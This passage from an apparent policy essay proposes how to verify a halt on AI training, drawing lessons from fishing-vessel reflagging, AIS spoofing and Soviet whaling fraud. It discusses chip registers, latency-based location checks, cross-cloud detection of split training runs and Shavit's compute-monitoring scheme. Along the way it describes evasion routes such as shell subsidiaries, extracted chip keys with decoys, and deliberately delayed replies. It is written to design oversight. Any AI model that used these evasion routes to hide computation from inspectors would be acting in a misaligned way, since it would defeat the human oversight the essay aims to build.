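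Ships also change flags for ordinary reasons, such as a sale abroad, which makes suspicious changes harder to spot. *Who owns reefer vessels?* (Bengtsson, Jouffray and colleagues, 2024) follows one refrigerated cargo ship that carried fruit as the *Agulhas Stream* under the flag of Curaçao. After a Malaysian company bought it in 2018, the ship was renamed the *Yong Xiang 9*, took the flag of Panama and began meeting fishing vessels at sea. By November 2023 it flew the flag of Vanuatu. The researchers could follow it because the International Maritime Organization (IMO) gives each hull a permanent number. Radio identities are less stable, and the 569 refrigerated ships in the study used 724 of them between 2017 and 2022.

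The same study shows that a ship's flag reveals little about who controls it. Greek owners had 48 of these ships, and none flew the Greek flag. Panama had 189 ships on its registry but was home to only one owner, whose single ship flew the flag of Togo. For 178 ships, the operating company differed from the beneficial owner, though it was typically the owner's subsidiary. Bengtsson and colleagues identified an owner for all but 16 ships by combining several databases. This is encouraging for anyone planning a chip register, although a database may name a parent company without showing who owns that company.

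Reflagging is common among fishing vessels too. In *Tracking Elusive and Shifting Identities of the Global Fishing Fleet* (2023), Park and colleagues combined ten years of satellite tracks with more than 40 public registries to reconstruct the histories of 35,000 fishing and support vessels. They found that 116 states were involved in reflagging, and about a fifth of them accounted for some 80 percent of it. Vessels mostly changed flags in a few busy ports, such as Las Palmas and Busan, and often did so without visiting either the old or the new flag state. According to *Scientific study fuses multiple data sources*, a summary by Park's organization, Global Fishing Watch, fleets that reflag a lot were more than five times as likely to consist of foreign-owned vessels. Nearly 20 percent of high-seas fishing came from vessels that were internationally unregulated or had no public authorization.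 The tracks cover few boats under 24 meters, so the study provides little evidence about small vessels.

### What the toothfish fleet did as enforcement tightened

Toothfish are large, valuable fish that live around the islands of the Southern Ocean. Members of the regional fisheries body, the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), have worked unusually hard to stop illegal fishing there. *Adapting to Regional Enforcement* (Österblom, Sumaila and colleagues, 2010) collects the public records of 147 suspected illegal activities by 72 vessels between 1995 and 2009, and divides them into three periods.

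| | 1995–1999 | 2000–2004 | 2005–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected activities | 39 | 41 | 67 |
| Vessels | 31 | 30 | 26 |
| Vessels seen more than once | 23% | 27% | 62% |
| Recorded changes of identity | 1 flag, no names | 5 names and flags | 9 flags, 17 names |
| Leading flags | Argentina 24%, Belize 21%, Chile 16% | Uruguay 23%, Russia 13% | Togo 38%, Equatorial Guinea 23% |
| Known landings | Port Louis 69%, Walvis Bay 23% | Port Louis 36%, Walvis Bay 21%, some in East Asia | One suspected landing |

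In the late 1990s, many of the suspect vessels flew the flags of CCAMLR members, mainly Argentina and Chile. By the second period, neither country had any suspect vessels left. Members had deregistered most of the ships that observers identified. Operators first re-registered their ships with other members, such as Uruguay and Russia, and with non-members that still responded to diplomatic pressure. They later moved to the registries of Togo and Equatorial Guinea, where CCAMLR's requests had little effect. By the time of the study, none of the illegal vessels still active was registered with a member, so CCAMLR's inspectors had no authority over them.

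Österblom and colleagues also compared the flag states on international indices of governance. Average scores for the rule of law, control of corruption and similar qualities fell steadily over the 15 years, while scores for political stability fell much less. Operators seem to have wanted governments too weak to control a fleet but stable enough to keep a registry open.

After Mauritius and Namibia eventually stopped recorded illegal landings at Port Louis and Walvis Bay, the illegal fishing fleet went to Asian ports or, reportedly, transferred its catch to other ships at sea.

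Observers can detect a name change only if they see the same ship twice, and patrols in the last period produced many more repeat sightings. That probably doesn't explain the whole increase in name changes, though. In the first period, about seven vessels were seen more than once, with no name changes and one change of flag. In the last period, about 16 were seen more than once, with 17 name changes and nine changes of flag.

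Enforcement did have some effect, as estimated illegal catches fell substantially over the period and many of the opportunists dropped out, leaving a smaller group of committed operators. Österblom and colleagues could not tell whether the missing ships had stopped fishing illegally or had gone to other oceans.

The officers' nationalities changed less than the ships' flags. Where the records gave the officers' nationality, 56 percent were Spanish in the first period, and every such record in the second period included Spaniards. The evidence is thin, because only 23 percent of the records in the first period and 37 percent in the second gave a nationality. But it suggests why several governments, including Spain's, turned to laws that apply to their own nationals whatever flag the ship flies.

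### Owners who stay out of reach

Those laws work only if investigators can find the people responsible. Fishing companies often spread ownership across several firms, some of them in tax havens. Le Billon, Ladefoged and Sumaila (2026) find in *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets* that beneficial owners can escape penalties this way even after officials have documented an offense, because tracing the chain of companies is slow, expensive and legally complicated.

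If penalties apply to each ship separately, an owner with a fleet can treat them as a business expense. In 2002, Australian authorities caught two Russian-flagged toothfish vessels, the *Volga* and the *Lena*. Evidence in the *Volga* case showed that the ship belonged to a fleet of at least seven, which allegedly had its own supply tanker and information on the movements of Australian patrols. The *Lena*'s master suggested that the fleet had sacrificed these two ships, its oldest, to protect the more valuable ones.

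An AI developer can form subsidiaries just as easily. If a register listed only legal owners, a dozen companies with one parent could each look like a small, unrelated holder of chips. The 16-chip limit would then apply to each company rather than to the group.

### Renting chips across borders

Unlike a ship's owner, who usually decides what the ship does, the owner of an AI chip often doesn't decide what it computes, because much of the industry runs on rented capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing each of five leading developers was using in December 2025. Comparing these estimates with Epoch AI's work on ownership shows how far chip use can differ from chip ownership.

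| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | Itself |

These are middle estimates with wide margins of error, and DeepMind's figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Even so, OpenAI was probably the largest user, and it would barely appear in a register of chip owners.

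Tenants can also change quickly. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's first data center in Memphis, which has a capacity of about 300,000 H100s. The deal changed who used the chips without requiring any to move or change owner. Some tenants, such as Microsoft, rent capacity from smaller cloud firms and sublet it to their own customers, so the company that signs the contract for a building may be two steps away from the company whose model is being trained there.

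The comparison with flags is closer when the tenant is in another country. Some Chinese companies have reportedly used leading American chips by renting them in data centers outside China, which US export controls still allowed in early 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the American response. Since November 19, 2026, advanced AI chips have required a license if they are for data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule makes a chip's legality depend on who is using it. Any halt would need the same principle, although this rule is only an export control against a rival.

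Malaysia's experience shows how hard chip rules are to enforce without a register. In November the government planned to notify 117 approved data center projects of Washington's requirements once it officially received them, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Two weeks later, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked the United States for the names of the companies importing Nvidia's advanced chips. Malaysian officials were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of the chip customers in their own country, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that the request was meant to help stop illegal re-exports to China.

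A weak flag state may not want to control its ships. Malaysia's government, by contrast, says it wants to enforce the rules and can send officers to any of the data centers, but it doesn't know whose chips are inside. A treaty could fix this comparatively easily by requiring sellers to send each host government the records they already keep.

A host government outside the treaty would have no duty to investigate chips or their owners. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, so an agreement between those two governments would cover most of the hardware from the start. If the same shares hold for the total at the end of 2025, the remaining 18 percent is about 3.6 million H100-equivalents. The toothfish record suggests that operators avoiding the rules would move to whichever country outside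 the agreement checked least. They could move in an afternoon if a data center there already had room for them, but it would take far longer if they had to build one.

### Finding one large job behind many accounts

Cloud companies are well placed to monitor their customers because they already meter what they sell, but a customer can divide a large job so that no single company sees all of it. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) compare this to splitting a bank transfer into amounts below the level that banks must report. They distinguish jobs divided into successive stages, jobs run in parallel under several accounts, and training disguised as some other kind of work.

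An inspectorate would need to add up each developer's computing across cloud companies. Suppose a developer rents 1,000 H100s for ten days from each of three companies in turn, continuing to train the same model. At 40 percent of peak speed, each company would record about 3.4 × 10²³ operations, roughly a third of the 10²⁴ ceiling in the draft treaty, but the three jobs together would exceed it. No company could detect the violation from its own records, even if they were perfect.

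Seferis and Fist propose that cloud companies report large jobs to one another or to a central body. The companies already have most of the data this would require. They know how many chips a customer reserved and for how long, how much electricity the job used, and how much data went in and out. They don't normally collect the customer's code or training data, for privacy reasons. The reports could use customer numbers in place of names. A central body would then look for jobs that are parts of the same training run. Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible, though they don't expect to make evasion impossible. They assume that a developer wants a finished model within about 18 months, and they would count the method a success if it stretched a hidden run to three years or more, because the resulting model would by then be behind the leading ones.

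Two of their assumptions look weaker under a strict halt. They expect fewer than ten cloud companies to be capable of training a frontier model, at a cost of around $100 million, but a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is far smaller. Renting 1,000 H100s for the necessary 29 days would cost about $1.4 million at $2 per GPU-hour, the rate Epoch AI uses to check CoreWeave's revenue. Dozens of companies might be able to supply that, and all of them would have to report. The draft treaty's monitoring of everything above 10²² FLOP would help. To escape notice, a developer would have to split a 10²⁴ FLOP run into at least a hundred separate jobs, and that many linked jobs should be easier to spot than three.

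The other assumption is that customer checks reveal who controls an account. The checks that Seferis and Fist describe rely on names, billing addresses, payment cards, internet addresses and similar details. These identify the account holder, which may be a newly formed company with no visible parent. Two subsidiaries of the same developer would receive different customer numbers, so their jobs would never be added together. Cloud reporting therefore depends on the beneficial owner entry in the register. The inspectorate, rather than each cloud company, should issue the customer numbers and give all companies under common control the same one.

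### What the register has to record

A ship can switch its registration to another country and keep fishing in the same place, but a large data center stays within reach of one government, which can send in officers or cut the power. That is more control than most flag states have over a trawler. A data center's tenants and corporate owners can change, though, and chips can be moved before they are installed, so a register of buildings would miss most changes.

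| Entry | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Permanent number, model and memory of each chip | The IMO number let researchers follow ships through new names and flags; a bare chip count doesn't show capacity |
| Present location, including storage and transit | Sales estimates give no locations, and millions of H100-equivalents may be waiting for installation |
| Legal owner, any co-owners and operator | Investors, cloud companies and landlords may each control part of a site |
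| Beneficial owner | Subsidiaries can make one large holder look like many small ones |
| Tenants and subtenants, with their beneficial owners | Leading developers rent chips that other companies own |
| Running total of operations for each tenant group and each model | A customer can divide one run among several providers |
| Dated record of every change | A past violation should stay attached to the chips and the people after a sale or a new company name |

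Inspectors could check chip numbers against the factory's records, and payments against the tenant list. But they would have to take the owner's word for which model a job belonged to until they had some way of checking the computation itself.

Companies will object to the tenant list, which would reveal how much computing each company buys. The inspectorate could keep the list confidential, as governments do with most vessel monitoring data, and publish only the sites and their owners. But chips without a named beneficial owner should stay switched off until someone supplies the name. Bengtsson and colleagues failed to find an owner for about 3 percent of the ships in their study, and the same share of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025 would be 600,000 H100-equivalents.

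Even an honest registry entry describes the chips only as they were on the day it was made. Investigators have alleged that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered from Nvidia. Nobody could have detected such a shortfall from the company's purchase records alone.

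## Tracking where registered chips are

A register entry becomes wrong as soon as somebody moves the chips, so the inspectorate needs a regular signal that each chip is still at its declared site. Fisheries regulators have collected location signals from ships for decades. Crews often switch off or falsify trackers they control, but many crews whose signals stop have done nothing illegal.

### Two ways to track a ship

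AIS, the public broadcast, is unencrypted. Shore stations and other ships can record the signal within about 20 miles (Nautilus, *How Illegal Fishing Ships Hide*, 2024), and small satellites now pick it up almost anywhere at sea. Researchers and campaigners can therefore study fishing without any government's permission. But the crew decides whether the equipment transmits, how often, and whether the position it sends is true (Ford, Peel and colleagues, *Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies in Automatic Identification Systems*, 2018). The law doesn't always require fishing vessels to carry AIS or to keep it on.

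A crew may not legally switch off its VMS unit, which reports confidentially to the licensing government, and rival boats can't receive the signal (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2022, *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*). But a coastal state often has no access to the VMS signal of a foreign ship just outside its waters, and nothing in the design stops a flag state from ignoring violations by its own fleet.

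A halt would need a signal that is compulsory, like VMS, and that more than one government receives. The Soviet Union could falsify its whaling reports because nobody outside its government had a separate record of the catch.

### Why crews go silent

Welch and colleagues made the first global estimate of how often fishing crews disable AIS. They looked for gaps in 3.7 billion messages sent by fishing vessels between 2017 and 2019. Many gaps have technical causes, such as crowded radio channels or a lack of satellites overhead, so the researchers kept only those that lasted at least 12 hours, began more than 50 nautical miles from shore, and occurred where satellites normally received more than ten positions a day from each vessel. The vessel also had to have transmitted frequently in the 12 hours before the gap. When the researchers tested this rule on gaps with known causes, it wrongly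 flagged 3.72 percent of those that were not deliberate, and 86 percent of the gaps it flagged were deliberate.

The rule flagged 55,368 suspected disabling events. More than 40 percent of the fishing vessels in these waters had at least one. The silences hid between 3.2 and 6 percent of all fishing vessel activity, or up to 4.9 million hours, depending on how one treats silences longer than two weeks. Tuna vessels that use large encircling nets had the highest share of hidden time, up to 21 percent.

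Welch and colleagues then compared where vessels went silent with where they only fished. The best overall predictor of silence was the presence of refrigerated cargo ships, which take on catches at sea. More than half of squid boats' silences began close enough to such a ship to transfer their catch. Silences also peaked around the 200-nautical-mile limit of national waters, and 96 percent of those near a boundary were next to a foreign country's waters. The *Oyang 77* disabled its AIS nine times beside Argentina's waters before the Argentine coast guard caught it fishing illegally inside them.

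Other silences had more innocent explanations. Tuna vessels tended to go silent near places with many pirate attacks, off West Africa and in the Arabian Sea. Trawlers did so in unusually productive waters, probably to hide good fishing grounds from competitors. The clearest case is Alaska, which accounted for 3 percent of the hidden time although its fisheries are among the most closely managed in the world. US authorities could still see the American trawlers there through VMS.

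One crew switched off the ship's AIS but left a second transmitter running on its fishing gear. That signal revealed a meeting with a cargo ship while the AIS was off, and the flag state confirmed that the vessels had transferred fish, which both had permission to do. Welch and colleagues can't say how many of the 55,000 events hid a crime, and the example of the Alaskan trawlers suggests that a high rate of switching off AIS is poor evidence of crime.

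Data center owners would have similar reasons to stop reporting their chips' locations. They may not want competitors to know where their newest chips are, and some isolate sensitive systems from the internet for security. Reports can also stop because cables break or technicians shut down equipment for repairs.

### How analysts catch false positions

A false position can do more harm than a missing one, because an analyst can see a gap and investigate it. The simplest test for false positions uses the ship's own data. *A Hybrid Framework for Maritime Surveillance* (do Nascimento, Alves and colleagues, 2024) treats a track as false if it crosses land, or if the ship would have needed to travel faster than 50 knots between two reported positions. In the paper's example, a vessel reported a speed of 3.2 knots, but its positions implied 92 knots.

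Analysts can also look for one identity that appears in two places at once. Global Fishing Watch's *IUU Fishing Risk Insights Dataset Release*, which extends the record of suspected disabling to 2025, counts the hours in which two ships' tracks overlap under the same identity number but different names. It lists these separately from suspected disabling and from gaps that analysts can't explain, which is sensible because each needs a different investigation.

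Detecting more careful deception requires evidence from outside the ship. Bjorn Bergman, an analyst at the nonprofit SkyTruth, caught the Russian-flagged tanker *Kapitan Schemilkin* broadcasting false positions during two periods from early 2022, according to the trade news site SeafoodSource. Its reported course and speed lacked the small variations of a real voyage. The antennas that received its signals were far out of range of the positions it reported, and satellite radar found no ship there. Near Malta, AIS tracks placed two tankers nearly ten miles apart when they were almost touching.

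Bergman says the most common false tracks from fishing vessels shift the latitude and longitude. Such a track keeps a realistic shape and speed, so the speed test would catch it only when the shift began or ended. Radar is a stronger check because it doesn't depend on anything the crew transmits. SkyTruth now automatically compares AIS with radar images from Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites, which pass over twice a week and detect ships longer than about 65 feet. The system flagged a trawler off Mauritania that seemed to jump miles in an instant. Bergman was still investigating in March 2024, so the case is evidence of false data but not yet of illegal fishing.

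Cryptographic signatures would make AIS signals much harder to fake, but about 200,000 ships would need new equipment. Signing messages from AI chips would require less new hardware, because many recent chips already contain a secret key they can use for this.

### How a chip could prove its location

The most developed method times a chip's replies. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes a network of trusted servers called landmarks. A landmark at a known location sends a chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark checks the signature and measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, or 200 kilometers in a millisecond, which gives a limit on how far away the chip can be:

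maximum distance in kilometers = 200 × one-way time in milliseconds

IAPS gives the example of a landmark in Osaka and a chip registered in Japan. Messages between Osaka and a data center in Tokyo take 4.665 milliseconds each way, so the chip can be at most 933 kilometers from Osaka, which rules out China. If someone had moved the chip to Shanghai, the time would be 24.24 milliseconds and the limit 4,848 kilometers. A circle with that radius around Osaka includes both Japan and much of China, so the reply would not show whether the chip had left Japan. Internet traffic often takes indirect routes, and an honest owner with a poor connection could get the same result.

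The calculation also assumes that nobody has a faster route than fiber. Radio and laser links can approach the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. At that speed, the Tokyo chip's limit grows to 1,400 kilometers, just far enough to include Shanghai. Nobody could cheat a test that assumes this speed, but IAPS estimates that more than half of the chips that are where they are registered to be might fail it. Putting landmarks closer to the registered sites would solve this problem.

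The best published methods have a typical error of less than 10 kilometers when many landmarks are nearby, but the error can reach 1,000 kilometers when there are few. This is accurate enough to show that a chip has left the country, though not that someone has moved it to another building in the same city. Satellite navigation is far more precise, but its signals rarely penetrate a data center, and researchers have built a device for about $200 that fakes them.

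An owner can also deliberately delay a chip's replies to make its position less certain. IAPS proposes a strict time limit, after which the location counts as unverified. Landmarks need protection too, because anyone who takes one over can report false times. This is a particular problem for a treaty, since a country's security services could easily reach the landmarks closest to its data centers.

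The system would be cheap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates less than $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The paper also notes that the system can't follow chips in shipment or storage, because a chip has to be running and connected to reply. The shortfall that investigators allege at Megaspeed would have appeared only as chips that never sent a first reply. The inspectorate should therefore set a deadline, counted from when a chip leaves the factory, for it to report from its declared site.

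### If someone extracts the key

A signed reply shows that some device holds the chip's key. If an owner can copy the key out of the chip, a decoy at the registered site can reply in the chip's place while the real chip is used elsewhere. The decoy's replies would arrive on time with valid signatures, and the duplicate-identity test wouldn't detect the swap as long as the real chip sent no replies.

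Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that Nvidia did not design its current protection to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think existing chips are probably not secure against the most capable governments. They estimate that better-protected chips would take at least two years to develop, and that these would take more than another year to make up most of the world's stock. A separate security processor, in a case that destroys the chip if someone opens it, might be ready sooner, but technicians would have to visit every existing chip to fit one.

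Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences that an owner can't copy. Their program makes the parts of a chip race to update a counter, and their finishing order differs from chip to chip. The maker would record each chip's results for many starting numbers before sale, and a landmark would later request the result for one of those numbers. In a test on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, a single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and using the better of two runs identified it every time.

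This is promising, but 24 chips is a very small sample when millions are in use, and nobody has shown that the fingerprints stay the same as chips age or heat up. Timing is a bigger problem because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. An owner who could run the program 1 percent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel 2,900 kilometers and back. For now, the method is better suited to confirming which chip an inspector has found than to measuring how far away a chip is.

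### Bills and products in late 2026

No law yet requires location checks, though the United States may soon adopt one. Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. In November, Congress was negotiating it as part of the annual defense bill, with a final text due in December, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. Either timed replies or periodic audits at the buyer's site would satisfy the rule. Rehman objects that the text doesn't require these audits to be random or unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them.

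The industry disagrees over whether the technology is ready. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, Nvidia's own staff told him privately that the company could implement them. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Other evidence supports his account, since developers have built a rudimentary version of the technology for H100 chips, and two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that Google already tracks its own AI chips.

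Nvidia also sells part of the system. In December 2025 it announced software that lets data center operators monitor all their chips. The product, Fleet Intelligence, was generally available by May 2026. It confirms the chips' identity cryptographically and can indicate which country they are in. Customers choose whether to install it.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends timed replies backed by physical inspections. CSET expects them to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to their shortcomings. It recommends that a certified third party run the servers, because a chip company would have a conflict of interest in reporting its own customers.

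| | AIS | VMS | Nvidia's software | What a halt would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the signal | Anyone with a receiver | The licensing government | The customer and Nvidia | The inspectorate, with access for each party to the treaty |
| Who may switch it off | The crew, in many cases legally | Nobody, while the vessel is under the rules | The customer | Nobody without giving notice |
| Who could falsify it | The crew | A crew that tampers with the unit, or a government that alters the records | A customer that tampers with the software or extracts a key | Someone who extracts a key or takes over a landmark |

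The Chip Security Act would cover only chips abroad, but most of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States. Verifying a halt would require the same checks on American data centers and on chips from Chinese makers, whose designs would need a comparable key. None of the bills before Congress described in these accounts would require this.

### What a silent tracker means

Suppose that 1 percent of operators are cheating. In a given month, 60 percent of the cheats go silent at some point, and so do 10 percent of the honest operators. These figures are only an illustration, but the result is typical of any search for a rare offense. Among 10,000 operators there are 100 cheats, of whom 60 go silent, and 9,900 honest operators, of whom 990 do. The chance that a silent operator is cheating is

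60 ÷ (60 + 990) ≈ 6 percent

An operator that goes silent is about six times as likely to be cheating as an operator picked at random, yet 94 percent of silent operators are honest. A rule that punished every silence would mostly punish honest operators, and it would miss the 40 cheats who kept answering.

The inspectorate can improve these odds most by reducing how often honest operators go silent. If only 1 percent of them did, the chance that a silence hid cheating would rise to 38 percent. Backup connections would help, as would requiring owners to announce maintenance in advance, although inspectors would have to check some of those announcements.

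They can also judge each silence by what is normal for the place. Ford and colleagues did this for ships in the Arafura Sea, between Australia and Indonesia, using a month of data from more than 400 vessels. Their model estimates *p*, the chance of receiving a signal from a given spot in any one hour, and then the probability of a silence lasting *L* hours:

*p* × (1 − *p*)ᴸ

Where half of the hourly signals normally arrive, a six-hour silence has a probability of 0.8 percent and deserves attention. Where only a tenth arrive, the probability is 5 percent. The model also compares each silence with the vessel's own history, so a ship with a faulty transmitter doesn't keep setting off alarms. The vessels it ranked as most suspicious included some with known links to illegal fishing, but also tugs, pilot boats and military ships. Ford and colleagues warn that if every crew in an area switches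 off, the model will treat silence there as normal. An inspectorate should therefore compare a country's data centers with those elsewhere as well as with one another.

### What should follow a silence

The first response should be automatic and require little effort. Another landmark tries to reach the chip, and the owner has a few hours to explain the fault. If the explanation is missing or doesn't fit the pattern, the inspectorate can ask for a live video tour or order the owner to send in specific chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship a chip, chosen at random by serial number, to a nearby embassy or similar office. An owner who had moved the chips to another country would struggle to meet that deadline. If a tenth of an owner's chips were missing, a random sample of 20 would include at least one missing chip 88 percent of the time.

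Inspectors should visit the site next, by a deadline that depends on how many chips have stopped reporting. A training run at the draft treaty's ceiling would take about a month on 1,000 hidden H100s but only three days on 10,000. Allowing for the time needed to move and install the hardware, inspectors can take a week to reach the smaller group but should reach the larger one within days. They should have the chips switched on and make them sign a new message on the spot, because labels can be faked. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had shipped servers to China and then shown inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial numbers.

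Some chips will permanently stop reporting because they fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which technicians replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a world stock of 20 million H100s would lose 90,000 a year, which is 90 times as many as a forbidden run needs. Owners should have to hand in failed chips before anyone removes them from the register.

Refusing an inspection after a tracker goes silent should itself count as a violation. Otherwise, a cheat could switch off the tracker, turn the inspectors away and still claim to be one of the 94 percent.

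Even a perfect record of locations wouldn't show what the chips were computing. A trawler's track can reveal that it was fishing, but a chip stays in its rack whatever it is running. An operator could therefore answer every landmark on time and carry out a forbidden run at the declared address. Writing in Tech Policy Press, a critic of the American bill gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running ordinary cloud services or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Inspectors still need location data, because they can't monitor a chip's work until they know where it is, so the critic goes too far in concluding that the data would be of little use.

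## Checking what registered chips compute

The cheapest way to find out what a chip is doing is to ask its owner. AI companies keep detailed records of their training runs, much as captains keep logbooks, and a treaty could require them to submit monthly summaries. Whaling countries submitted similar reports for decades. Researchers can now compare the Soviet Union's reports with its true catch, so whaling is an unusually good test of how reliable such declarations are.

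### The Soviet whaling returns

Under the whaling convention of 1946, countries had to report the number, species, sex, length and location of the whales they killed. The Soviet Union submitted false figures and kept the true ones secret. Ivashchenko and Clapham compare the two sets in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, using formerly secret industry reports and interviews with whalers and scientists. Soviet fleets killed about 533,000 whales but reported about 355,000.

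| Whales | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Antarctic fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| North Pacific sperm | 132,505 | 157,680 |
| All species, Antarctic | 185,768 | 338,336 |
| All species, North Pacific | 169,615 | 194,177 |

The fleets hid protected species almost completely but reported more fin whales than they caught. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell corrected the North Pacific figures and found false numbers for 8 of the 12 species hunted there. They believe that some of the numbers were inflated to hide the illegal catches. An auditor who checked only the North Pacific total would have found it about 13 percent too low and missed the worst of the fraud. An AI company could likewise report the right amount of computing but lie about what kind it was.

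Soviet inspectors sailed with the fleets, and in 1966 they recorded that 73 percent of one fleet's catch broke the rules. Two years later, inspectors on the same fleet imposed strict penalties until Moscow told them to help meet the production target instead. A domestic regulator is therefore a poor check on a government that has decided to cheat.

The false catch reports also led the International Whaling Commission to write a worse rule. Soviet crews in the North Pacific killed many undersized female sperm whales but reported large numbers of males. The Commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males, and lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 meters to encourage them to hunt females, which were already scarce. An AI inspectorate would run the same risk if it adjusted its thresholds using companies' own accounts of their medium-sized runs.

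There were plenty of warnings. Humpbacks off eastern Australia and New Zealand collapsed within a few years in the early 1960s. Soviet fleets returned two tags that they said came from a sperm whale and a fin whale, but researchers had fired both into humpbacks. Scientists assessing the stocks mostly ignored the Soviet data because it was so erratic. But nobody formally accused the Soviet Union at the Commission, partly because Norway feared that the Soviets would walk out. The truth emerged only in 1994. The introduction to a memoir by the Soviet whale biologist Berzin describes how several scientists had preserved the real data at considerable personal risk.

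Norway proposed international observers in 1954, but the Soviet Union, often with Japan's help, blocked them until 1972. According to *Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2016), Japan reported that 98.1 percent of the female sperm whales it caught in the Southern Hemisphere from 1960 to 1971 were at least 11.6 meters long. In true measurements from a Soviet fleet in similar waters, the share was 2.8 percent. After observers came aboard, Japan's figure fell to 9.1 percent. But the legal minimum length dropped to 9.2 meters the same year, which also gave crews less reason to exaggerate, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the fall was due to observers.

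Some cheating continued. Soviet ships carried Japanese observers while the Soviet Union was selling whale meat to Japan, and Ivashchenko and Clapham report that some of these observers knew about illegal catches and went along with them. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* describes observers recording three undersized whales as two larger ones. If only American and Chinese inspectors checked each other's data centers, the two countries could strike a similar bargain, which is a good reason to include inspectors from other countries.

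These false returns, nearly all from before the moratorium, show how a government reports when it wants to keep an industry running. A country that keeps its data centers during a halt is in the same position.

### What cameras did to fishing logbooks

Reports from private crews can be just as unreliable. In one Australian sardine fishery, crews reported only 1.9 percent of the dolphin deaths that independent observers recorded. But crews' reports can improve quickly when somebody checks them.

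From July 2015, Australia required cameras on many longline and gillnet boats. Analysts reviewed about 10 percent of each boat's hauls, compared them with the logbook and told the crew what they found. In *Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers*, Emery, Noriega and colleagues (2019) compared logbooks from the first two years with those from the six years before. On the longliners, reported discards of the target species roughly doubled, and reported encounters with seabirds rose ninefold, from 0.0006 to 0.0054 per thousand hooks. The catch that crews kept, which officials already checked on landing, did not rise significantly. One would expect this pattern if the cameras had changed what crews wrote down and not how they fished. Emery and colleagues can't rule out changes in the number of animals, but consider them an unlikely explanation for so many species at once.

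The auditing seems to have mattered more than the equipment. In a Palau trial where nobody audited logbooks at random or gave crews feedback, boats with cameras reported much the same as boats without them. For the Australian gillnet boats, managers said early on that they would tolerate incomplete discard records, and the discards that crews reported did not increase for most species.

New Zealand had a similar experience. In *Increased fisher-reporting of seabird captures during an electronic-monitoring trial*, Tremblay-Boyer and Abraham (2020) found that reported seabird captures about doubled on boats with cameras, though the boats were volunteers. The country then extended the program to as many as 300 vessels, the last of which had to comply from May 2025, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *On-board cameras for commercial fishing vessels*. By April 2024, reported dolphin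 captures had risen sevenfold and reported discards had risen 46 percent (RNZ, 2024). Seafood New Zealand, an industry body, fairly objects in *the value add of cameras* that large percentages can reflect only a few animals.

Filming a rack of chips would not show what they are computing. The AI equivalent of a camera on a fishing boat has to record something about the computation itself, without revealing the owner's models or its customers' data.

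### Shavit's scheme of 2023

Much of the later work starts from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which takes its title from a language model. The scheme has five steps:

1. At random moments, each chip's built-in control software freezes the chip briefly and copies the part of the model in its memory. It then calculates a hash, a short code that anyone with the same data can recompute but that nobody can turn back into the data. The owner keeps the copy, and the hash stays on the chip or goes to a server that the inspectorate trusts.
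2. The owner keeps a transcript of every run, consisting of the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the whole model saved at intervals.
3. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, look for tampering and collect the hashes. For each hash, the owner has to produce the transcript of the run it came from.
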